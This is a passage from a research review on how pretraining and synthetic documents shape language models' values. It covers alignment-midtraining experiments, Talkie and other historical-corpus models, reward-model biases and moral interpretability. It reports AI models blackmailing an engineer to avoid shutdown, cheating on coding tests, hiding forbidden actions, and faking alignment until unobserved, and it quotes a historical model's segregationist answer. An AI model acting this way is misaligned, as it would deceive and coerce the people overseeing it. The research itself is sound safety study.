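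The added text worked even when it came late. In some runs, the team added 500 million tokens only during mid-training, or only in a final stage that made up about 1% of the base model's training. This was a tenth of the original amount and about 0.09% of all the text, but it changed the base models' choices more than spreading the documents throughout training did. After post-training, the rate was 15.2% for the model that got good examples only in the final stage and 13.2% for the model that got them throughout.

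The average score on seven tests of general ability fell modestly, by two to four points. With good examples throughout training, the score on PIQA, a test of physical intuition, fell from 66% to 55%.

### How closely the added text matched the test

For each article question in the test, the team generated about 2,800 synthetic documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses well, and about as many in which it chooses badly. A model could therefore do well on those questions by reproducing what AIs do in similar situations in its training data.

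The textbook questions are a partial answer, because the team wrote no documents for them and the good examples still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. The model evidently learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. But the textbook questions have the same format and author (Claude Opus 4.5) as the other questions, and they cover the same kinds of danger. The documents about misbehaving AIs had no effect on the model's answers to the textbook questions.

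Critics also object on theoretical grounds that no such text could distinguish a sincerely well-behaved AI from one that behaves well until it is sure nobody is testing it. They argue that both characters predict every document equally well, so if training works like Bayesian updating, the documents can't make the sincere character more likely relative to the pretender.

One reply is that stories can show AIs that have worked for many years, with plenty of chances to betray people, and never have. An AI that was only pretending to be trustworthy would have to be implausibly patient to behave this way, so these stories should gradually make the pretender explanation less likely. They only work against a pretender that would act in the situations they describe, so they don't help with one that is waiting for a situation no author has thought of.

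The researchers have also withdrawn an early draft's claim that post-trained models drift back towards their pretraining tendencies when trained further on unrelated quizzes and Python problems. The result did not hold when they repeated the test with around a hundred times as much data. The later paper claims only that the effects of the added text persist through such training.

### The same documents in a stronger model

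OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs. Another trained on the same number of documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third skipped this step. All three then learned to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and similar areas, mainly by reinforcement learning. This stage included no safety training.

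The three models ranked in the expected order on the original multiple-choice questions, but the differences between them were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*, and all three chose the aligned action much more often.

The order did not hold on seven tests that used chat. These included tests of compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT use, and behavior in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The two models trained on extra documents had similar scores on five of the seven. The one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better on the blackmail test, and the one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better on difficult questions about human well-being. On every test, both did at least as well as the model trained without extra documents.

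In the third group of tests, the models acted as agents and could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. On tests other than the original questions, further reinforcement learning affected the scores more than the documents did.

Documents about misbehaving AIs did not make the model's conduct worse, which suggests that its defaults don't simply follow the balance of its text. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making the subject of alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. The company also notes that the documents might have made models better at recognising a test, and that 340 million tokens may be too few. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an effect from more text, or from text added earlier. But it does show that a clear change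 on quiz questions can disappear in more realistic settings.

### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose to study concern for animals, a value that developers rarely train for, which made the effect of their own text easier to see. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write imitation reports and policy papers from a template. The documents describe animal welfare as something competent institutions consider and benefit from considering, but never state that anyone ought to care about animals. They also claim that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other species.

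The test, called ANIMA, has 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife management and research ethics. A language model grades each answer pass or fail on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it suggests a cheap alternative that would harm fewer animals. The score is the average across criteria. A tested model that refuses to discuss the subject scores poorly.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 of the documents, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies further on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

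| Ordinary examples seen afterwards | Trained on documents (%) | Trained on questions and answers (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 0.5 |

The comparison favours the documents at the start, because they supplied 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the answers only 0.19 million. The last row is also hard to interpret. The model trained on questions and answers gained ten points between 2,500 and 5,000 examples without any new text about animals, so part of the score must reflect general skill at answering questions.

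Another possible problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and marked the answers. In a separate comparison, training on documents by Gemini led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini writes better training data, but the same pattern would appear if Gemini gave higher marks to answers in its own style.

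The rapid loss seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where the effect outlasted millions of example conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain this, because they added documents to a model that had already been through post-training. But when they started from a base model in another experiment, ordinary example answers still greatly reduced the score. The amount of text may matter more, since *Alignment Pretraining* used about a thousand times as many tokens in its main runs.

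One result did last through ordinary instruction training. Models trained on the animal documents scored higher on a 15-question test, mostly about compassion towards people, than models trained on documents about urban density. Text about one kind of value can apparently affect another, and here the training text wasn't about humans. WebOrganizer puts farming under Industrial, so a page on the welfare of farmed hens might not count even towards the broad human share.

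### Advice, a constitution and stories

Anthropic used related methods on Claude after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent their shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behaviour largely to pretraining. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats. They suggest that in situations outside that training, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and acts as an AI in such a story would. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a similar scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

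Sonnet 4 was first trained on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very like those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained explicit reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

Training on three million tokens of advice worked just as well. In these conversations, the assistant helps a user think through a situation where the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant itself is not put in that situation. The dataset was 1/28 the size of the largest set of test-like examples, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader automated audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer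 to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, the rate was 19%.

The advice took the form of chats, so training on it is closer to post-training than to pretraining. To test the model's earlier expectations more directly, Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs follow it. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation well.

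In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories whose characters modelled good mental health by setting boundaries and staying calm under criticism. This reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with using the other documents alone. They don't know whether the psychological content was necessary, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have had the same effect.

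The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. That training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions to technical problems. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between the two companies' results. Their results agree on blackmail, where OpenAI's model also did better after training on text about well-behaved AIs.

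Kutasov and colleagues are cautious about how far such training carries over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on examples resembling the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those examples. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, because they had learned a description of Claude without fully applying it to themselves.

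A later assessment from the same company is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Opus 4.5, so these methods evidently don't prevent all such behaviour. Both accounts can be true if good explanations and varied documents generalize better than most alignment training does, but still not reliably.

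### Toxic text and the limits of removal

There is less evidence on toxic text, but it also suggests that removing bad examples is a poor way to make a model behave well. *Alignment Pretraining* cites two 2025 studies, one by Maini and others and one by Li and others, which found that some toxic text in pretraining helps a model learn to represent harmful output and can make the final model safer. A model that has never encountered an insult may be harder to train not to use one. This is consistent with the result that the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs improved more than expected in post-training.

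Removal can also fail because researchers don't know which text produces the trait. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied example answers used to fine-tune models at Google DeepMind. For two traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, they found small sets of prompts that seemed to cause the trait. Deleting those prompts didn't remove the trait, but having a different model write the answers to them did.

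Engels and Nanda studied post-training, but their result raises the question of whether all the synthetic documents here carry some habits of the models that wrote them. Language models with safety training wrote both the stories about misbehaving AIs and the stories about good ones. If some of their habits passed into the text, that might help explain why both sets improved the scores of OpenAI's model. No one has tested this. A useful control would be documents by the same models on a neutral subject, like the ones about urban density in the animal study.

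### Small additions and the total human share

The amount of added text was a poor guide to its effect, both within and between experiments.

| Experiment | Added text | Effect on the main test | Later or more distant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 5.5 billion tokens (about 1%) | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% | 9% after post-training, against 34% without it |
| OpenAI | 0.34 billion tokens | Small improvement | No consistent benefit over documents about misbehaving AIs |
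| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5 million tokens | 36-point lead over questions and answers | Half a point after 5,000 ordinary examples |
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice | 3 million tokens | Misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 1% | Better results on a broader audit |

The content of the text mattered far more than the amount. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing 9.3% of the pretraining text reduced misaligned choices by 14 points, or 1.5 points for each percent removed. Adding 1% reduced them by 36 points, about 24 times as much per token, because nearly all of the added documents described an AI making the kind of choice presented in the test.

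None of these results could have been predicted from the total human share. A page about how an AI system behaves falls mainly under Science & Technology or Software, which are outside all three definitions. If the original text had the same mix of subjects as other text chosen by DCLM's filter, adding 1% of such pages would have lowered its narrow human share from 33.5% to about 33.2%. A count by subject would therefore show slightly less text about people in the training data of the model whose choices improved the most.

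Ordinary text about people may still be necessary. A story in which an AI refuses to deceive its developers can teach a model little unless the model has already learned what deception is and why people object to it. That knowledge presumably comes from human disputes, confessions and novels. The stories about mental health depend even more clearly on human psychology. None of the experiments removed ordinary text about people, so they can't show how much of it a model needs.

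These experiments also don't show whether text about human conduct shapes an assistant's conduct as strongly as text about AI does. Brazilek and Tidmarsh came closest to testing this by comparing two sets of documents about animal welfare, only one of which described AI systems as compassionate. The model trained on the documents about compassionate AIs scored noticeably higher. An assistant may therefore learn more about how to behave from a few documents about assistants than from many about the same value in other settings.

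## Models trained only on historical text or on data without people

Experiments that add or remove a little text leave the rest of the corpus in place, so their models still train on an enormous amount of text about people. Other experiments replace the whole corpus. Several teams have trained models only on text from before 1931 or before 1914, and others have trained networks on brackets or grids of cells, which contain nothing about people.

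### Talkie and its modern twin

Telling a modern model to write as if it were 1914 is much cheaper than training a new one, but Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that it worked poorly. They asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914. A classifier that estimates when a text was written dated most of the results to the twenty-first century, even when the prompt included twenty examples. After further training on period passages, the model's output was no longer distinguishable from genuine text by the classifier, but people could often tell the difference. When expert readers had to pick the genuine passage out of four, they chose it 56% of the time and the retrained model's version 30% of the time.

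*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, and in principle none of it is modern. The researchers stopped at the end of 1930 because works published up to then are in the public domain in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computing on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. One of their aims was to learn which findings about language models hold for human language in general and which hold only for the web.

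The two models scored similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on knowledge tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. A model can evidently learn English without blogs, forums or product pages.

Transcription errors probably account for some of the remaining gap. All of Talkie's text was originally on paper, and conventional transcription software turns difficult pages into near-gibberish. In a controlled test, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computing on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple clean-up rules raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts. The twin learned from cleaner text, so a difference between the two models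 could be due to transcription errors rather than the age of the text.

Later facts also leaked into the corpus through modern books catalogued with the wrong date and old books with new introductions or footnotes. An earlier, smaller Talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a filter meant to catch anachronistic documents.

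Post-training also exposed Talkie to modern influence. Levine and colleagues first made example conversations from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's answers and trained the model towards the ones Claude preferred, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. Finally, they trained Talkie on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller version wrote in listicles after this process. Claude rated how well Talkie followed instructions, not its morals, but Levine and colleagues accept that a modern judge inevitably shapes the model's behaviour. The etiquette manuals may have countered this influence, since they consist largely of rules about how to treat people.

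### Moral verdicts from before 1931

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing the morals of old and modern models, though it tested how well people could predict the models' judgments. The study assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to either Talkie or GPT-5.5. After chatting with their model, participants saw four unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. For each, they had to predict whether the model would call it good, bad or neither, and what reason it would give. They had three attempts per sentence and received a score from 0 to 5 after each attempt.

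Participants predicted Talkie's answers almost as well as GPT-5.5's, with average best scores of 4.27 and 4.43. Talking to Talkie also lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good, from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. The rating fell less in the GPT-5.5 group, from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today did not change significantly in either group.

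The study's appendix has a more useful result on how a corpus affects a model's values. Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve sentences in the full set, which also covered contraception, spanking, the death penalty and interracial marriage. Two models choosing sides at random would disagree on about six.

Several design choices probably increased that number. Yakura and colleagues took the items from old opinion surveys and describe them as contested positions, not a neutral sample of moral topics. Four came from a pool they had ranked by how far public opinion had moved since the question was first asked. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a position in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers forced it to choose a side. The two models might well agree on whether it is wrong to betray a friend or cheat a customer, but the study did not include such questions.

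The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the training corpus, because GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in size, style and post-training too. Yakura and colleagues point out that Talkie's modern twin would make a better comparison, but they didn't use it. Their paper also describes Talkie as instruction-tuned in one place and as having no instruction tuning in another. This matters because only the instruction-tuned version had Claude as a judge.

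It is also unclear whether Talkie's verdicts match those of people alive in 1930. Yakura and colleagues compared the verdicts with the oldest available polls, taken between 1936 and 1969, and found agreement on five of eight items. Coin flips would match at least five 36% of the time. The polls also came up to four decades after 1930, so a mismatch could mean that opinion had changed.

Still, the answers are recognisably human. Talkie's answers described spanking as justifiable because it keeps the child from doing worse, and the death penalty as justifiable because murder is so dreadful a crime. They described marriages between people of different races as unsuccessful because racial differences are hostile to harmony. Deterrence, deserved punishment and a happy marriage are ordinary moral reasons, and a modern writer could defend interracial marriage by appealing to the couple's happiness.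 Participants also found that the model's answers endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups unequally, an inconsistency that was common among the people who wrote its training text.

*The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) criticises the Talkie project for relying on easily obtained printed English, which white, male and elite writers probably dominated. When Polay and colleagues asked Talkie whether it would let a black professor teach its child, it answered no and argued for segregation. A casual user might take this as the general opinion of 1930, although many people who would have rejected it at the time were less likely to be published. According to the paper, the Talkie team thought safety training would bias the model. Polay and colleagues reply that the choice of dataset had already biased it.

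### Other tests of how much an old corpus changes

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues tried harder to keep modern influence out of TypewriterLM, which they describe in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model for about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it books from Harvard's library. For post-training, they limited each example answer to words from a particular historical passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still helped to write and select the questions, but could not put their own phrasing into the answers.

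This approach limits the leakage of facts fairly well. Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on 1,744 events. TypewriterLM recognised at most 0.6% of the events after its cutoff, and Talkie at most 0.9%. This is weaker evidence of low leakage for TypewriterLM than for Talkie, because TypewriterLM recognised only about a fifth of the events before its cutoff. The team traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a long-running serial that the catalogue had dated by its first volume. Later volumes of such a serial could contain later attitudes to race as well as later facts, and Luo and colleagues warn that leaked social values would be hard to detect.

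They also found that the style of a test affects the result. They rewrote 2,048 everyday questions from HellaSwag to suit a setting before 1800, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM answered 40% of the rewritten questions correctly, compared with 36% of questions on similar topics in modern wording. The modern model Qwen3-4B scored 54% on the rewritten questions, down from 66%. Style could also affect the results of a moral questionnaire, because a model trained on old text may seem to hold a different view when it has only misread a modern question.

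One published comparison of how well models represent a period, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), includes the modern twin. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. A question might ask for a missing sentence, a fact known at the time, or a reply in the voice of a particular kind of writer, such as an Indian historian of the 1920s. One score is based on whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. For the other, the model writes its own answer and a judge assesses it.

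| Model | Method | Missing text (%) | Writing in a given voice (%) | Knowledge and inference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | Probability | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Modern twin, base | Probability | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Talkie, post-trained | Own answer | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Own answer | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Since Talkie and its twin had the same design and computing, most of the difference between the first two rows must come from their text. It is less clear what this difference shows about outlook. Underwood and colleagues note that style largely determines the probability of a long answer, and that some models trained on recent text do worse than chance because they assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to an authentic one. The test also doesn't include a moral questionnaire. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking rules from a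 1910 conduct book and measuring how the probability a model assigns to each one changes with date, country and genre, but they don't think any current model is good enough for this.

The last row shows that some of the pessimism about prompting was unwarranted. On average, GPT-4o's answers read as though they were written 79 years after the target date, while GPT-6 Astra's are off by only four years. GPT-6 Astra still caricatures the past, for instance by making women in fiction too pious, but it can write as a Victorian far better than Talkie can, even though its defaults are presumably modern. Training on a culture's text seems to matter more for what a model does without instructions than for which outlooks it can portray when asked.

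*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to a controlled series. It trained three small models of Classical Chinese with the same architecture and settings but different cutoff dates. For the model whose corpus ended in 1840, accounts of events after that date were 1.33 times as hard to predict as accounts of events up to 1820, relative to a modern model. Adding later court records lowered the ratio to 1.16. The test does not measure values, but the same models could be used to study them, as could Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Yakura and colleagues propose continuing one model's training to 1950 in two versions, with and without text about the Second World War.

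### A different culture, but not less of it

Talkie's corpus and the web are both largely about people. Levine and colleagues don't publish the corpus's mix of subjects, but its case law belongs to Crime & Law, and its newspapers presumably contain plenty of politics, crime and religion. Its patents and scientific journals lower the human share. FineWeb comes from Common Crawl, so its narrow human share is probably near the 25.5% that Wettig and colleagues' labels give for ordinary web text. Talkie's share could be somewhat higher or lower, but there is no reason to think it is close to zero.

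Comparing Talkie with a modern model tests which culture a model absorbs. If Talkie disapproves of something that the modern model accepts, the most likely explanation is that the people who wrote its training text disapproved of it. That supports the view that a model's defaults follow the balance of text about each situation. It doesn't show what would happen if nine-tenths of the text about people were removed and the balance within the remainder stayed the same.

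Historical models offer a cleaner test of how human-written text affects a model. Talkie's training text dates from before 1931, so no chatbot wrote any of it, apart from any later text that leaked in. Developers of recent open models, by contrast, have used up to 45% synthetic text. If the base version of Talkie reasons about people much as other models do, synthetic text can't be the source of that ability.

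### Training on brackets, cells and code

Some pretraining text, such as the balanced brackets in *Procedural Pretraining*, is neither about humans nor written by them. Other researchers have found that training on such text also helps models with language.

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, first trained networks on music, Java code or artificial sequences of matched symbols. They then froze most of each network and let it learn only a Spanish vocabulary. Networks first trained on structured data predicted Spanish better than those first trained on random data, although the two stages had no words in common. The networks apparently benefited from learning that a symbol can depend on a particular earlier one, as a closing bracket depends on its opening bracket and a verb on its subject.

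Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, briefly trained a one-billion-parameter model on a formal language, whose strings follow strict nesting rules, before training it on English. With this first stage, the model needed a third fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss on English. Some attention heads (parts of the network that relate one token to another) that developed during the first stage remained important for grammar afterwards.

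Cellular automata are even further from human life. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule sets its next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained language models on patterns generated by different rules, then tested how well the models could learn reasoning puzzles and predict chess moves. Models trained on complex patterns did better than those trained on uniform or repeating ones, and models trained on very chaotic patterns often did badly too.

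Transfer also works in the other direction. Levine and colleagues gave small and large historical models a few examples of Python and asked them to write new programs. The models had no knowledge of digital computers, but they sometimes succeeded with one-line programs or small changes to an example. One model turned a cipher's encoding function into a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

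None of these studies measured values. A network trained only on cells can't answer a moral question, so researchers would first have to teach it a language, and almost any text they used would contain some human norms. The experiments show that many of the mechanisms a model uses to process language can develop without text about people. They don't show whether a model that developed those mechanisms this way would end up with different values from other models after training on the same English text.

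Code is a less extreme case of data without people. Even the most code-heavy models in Petty and colleagues' study were trained on about 13 billion tokens of English, more than enough to include a lot about people.

### An experiment that would test the human share

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of text about people from almost nothing upwards and then measured the models' values. Researchers could do this by training models with seven billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, which is enough for Olmo 2 models of that size to begin tracking false beliefs. The narrow human share might be about 0, 1, 5, 25, 50 and 85% in different runs. Technical English, code and mathematics would fill the rest, so that every model learned English. If technical topics make up 15.5% of Essential AI's 24 trillion tokens, as they do of Wettig and colleagues' corpus, they would supply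 about 3.7 trillion tokens, which is more than enough.

Removing nearly all text about people would be harder than removing text written after a cutoff date, because pages about people can't be filtered by date. Suppose a topic classifier makes errors at the rate assumed earlier and puts narrow pages that make up 1.2% of the corpus under other topics. After we remove everything labelled as narrow, those pages are about 1.7% of what remains, or 8 billion tokens in a run of 500 billion. That is about one and a half times the amount of synthetic text that greatly changed the models' choices in *Alignment Pretraining*. Testing the finished model might not expose the problem. Liu found text from after the cutoff in the Chinese corpus that none of the tests on the model had revealed. The filter would need to work on passages instead of topics, so that it also caught text such as a patient reply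 to a beginner on a physics forum.

All the models would go through the same post-training, but the researchers should measure values before and after, because a modern judge model like the one used for Talkie could push every model towards its own preferences and hide a real difference. Some of the runs should also separate the effect of the amount of text about people from the effect of its share of the training data, as Petty and colleagues did with code.

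A model that has read almost nothing about people may choose badly only because it doesn't understand the question. Researchers could check for this by asking each question in several wordings and reversing the order of the options. A model that gives the same bad answer every time has a leaning, while one whose answers change with the wording has none that the test can detect. They would also need several random seeds per mixture. If scores vary by $s$ points between seeds, and each mixture has $k$ of them, the standard error of the difference between two mixtures is

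$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.$$

With a spread of two points and three seeds, this is 1.6 points, small enough to detect a difference of about five.

The experiment is computationally feasible. The usual estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives $2.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations for each run, about the same as for Talkie. Six mixtures with three seeds each would take roughly a third of the computation used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model.

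If a model only needs enough text to form a concept of human values, its scores should rise steeply at first and then level off as the share of text about people grows. If the share itself matters, the scores should keep rising from 25% to 85%. Two more mixtures could each have a 25% share, with one drawing its text about people from before 1931 and the other from the modern web. If the models trained on these two mixtures disagree more than the models with shares of 5% and 50%, then whose writing a developer uses matters more than how much of it is about people.

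## What finished models' values show about their pretraining

No one has run that experiment yet, so researchers who want to know where a model's values came from mostly study finished models, whose training text they did not choose and often cannot see. They compare a base model with the assistant its developer made from it, or one developer's models with another's. These comparisons can show that pretraining influenced a model's values, but identifying which text influenced them is much harder.

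### Freedom or love

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores in reinforcement learning. To make one, they train a language model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If this training worked perfectly, the choice of starting model wouldn't matter.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that pretraining influences a reward model's values. They asked ten leading reward models, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, 54 versions of a question like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions asked for the worst thing instead. For each version, the models scored every token in their vocabularies as a possible answer. The team checked how high each model ranked the words on two lists from psychology. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills",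 concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. When the models were asked about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten favourite answers included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

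The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that two of the underlying base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 of the nouns. It was therefore present before any post-training. To see how large it was compared with other differences between the families, Christian and colleagues used a standard result about reinforcement learning. If training rewards good answers but penalises straying from the original model $\pi_0$, the best possible result is

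$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Solving for $r$ gives $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a constant. One can therefore take any two models and calculate which rewards would turn the first into the second. For turning Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" earned a higher reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In nearly every case, the gap grew with the size of the models.

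The team also trained their own reward models, using the same data and settings for a small Llama and a small Gemma. With 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap narrowed early and then stayed about the same for the last two-thirds of training. With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took roughly 100,000 to offset the difference. That wasn't enough for reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. Other researchers' reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

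The training runs started from instruction-tuned models, so the initial gap included any effects of Meta's and Google's post-training. The result for the base models is therefore better evidence about pretraining. Choosing "Freedom" as a one-word answer is also limited evidence of what a model values, although Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer answers followed the same pattern.

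### Directions for five moral concerns

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looks for values inside the network, using a psychological theory that divides morality into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It covers seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and the instruction-tuned version of each.

For each concern, they collected about 200 short scenarios; those for care, for example, included acts of cruelty. They ran each scenario through a model and recorded the model's internal state at the last token. They averaged these states and subtracted the average for a contrasting set, which contained either scenarios about the other concerns or scenarios that merely broke a convention. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space. They tested the direction on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, measuring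 how far along it the model's internal state lay for each post.

All five directions separated the relevant posts from the comparison texts in all seven base models, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The separation was typically largest for authority and smallest for loyalty. The weakest separation reported was small, with a relevant post outscoring a comparison text slightly more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figures are somewhat too high because the researchers reported the network layer with the widest separation in each case.

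Post-training changed the directions differently in each family. It sharpened care in the 8-billion-parameter Llama (by 0.35) and sanctity in Mistral (by 0.25), but weakened all five directions in the smallest Qwen. The 70-billion-parameter Llama barely changed. The researchers also pushed each model's internal state along a direction and measured how much its questionnaire answers shifted. After post-training, the answers shifted a quarter to a half as much as before in the Qwen models, but more than three times as much in the smaller Llama. These results suggest that pretraining supplies the distinctions and each developer's post-training strengthens or weakens them.

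### Moral judgment or judgment in general

A model component that reacts to a moral prompt may be reacting to something other than its moral content. The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, distinguished between reactions to these three features in 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

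The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differed in only a few tokens. One moral pair contrasted comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs concerned prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They then ran a model on the worse phrase in each pair, but replaced one attention head's output with the output it had produced for the better phrase. If the model's verdict became more favorable, that head helped to produce the verdict.

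The models apparently use the same mechanism for moral and non-moral judgments. In each model, the team had already picked out the ten heads that seemed most specific to moral prompts. On the new pairs, those heads contributed about as much to verdicts about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence as to moral ones. The ratio between the two was 1.00 (interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't.

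Liga and colleagues also tested features, which are recurring patterns that a separate network extracts from a model's internal state. At one layer of a small Llama, the features that seemed to mark moral content mostly detected the word "morally". Their average activity on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the last word changed from "morally" to "typically". Ending neutral prompts with "morally" raised it from 0.001 to 0.096.

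This is a bigger problem for the features in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* than for its directions, because the researchers derived the directions from whole scenarios and contrasted some of these with breaches of convention. Liga and colleagues agree that models represent the difference between kinds of norm. When prompted to say what sort of matter a phrase was about, the models favoured the annotators' answer 81 to 92% of the time. But this representation contributes little to the models' moral verdicts. Removing the direction that carries it weakened them by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

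Nearly the same heads mattered before and after instruction tuning, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97, so this general mechanism comes from pretraining. A model might have learned it from any text that contains judgments, including restaurant reviews and complaints about a builder. Much of that text counts only towards the broad human share, so the narrow share may leave out some of the text that teaches a model to evaluate conduct.

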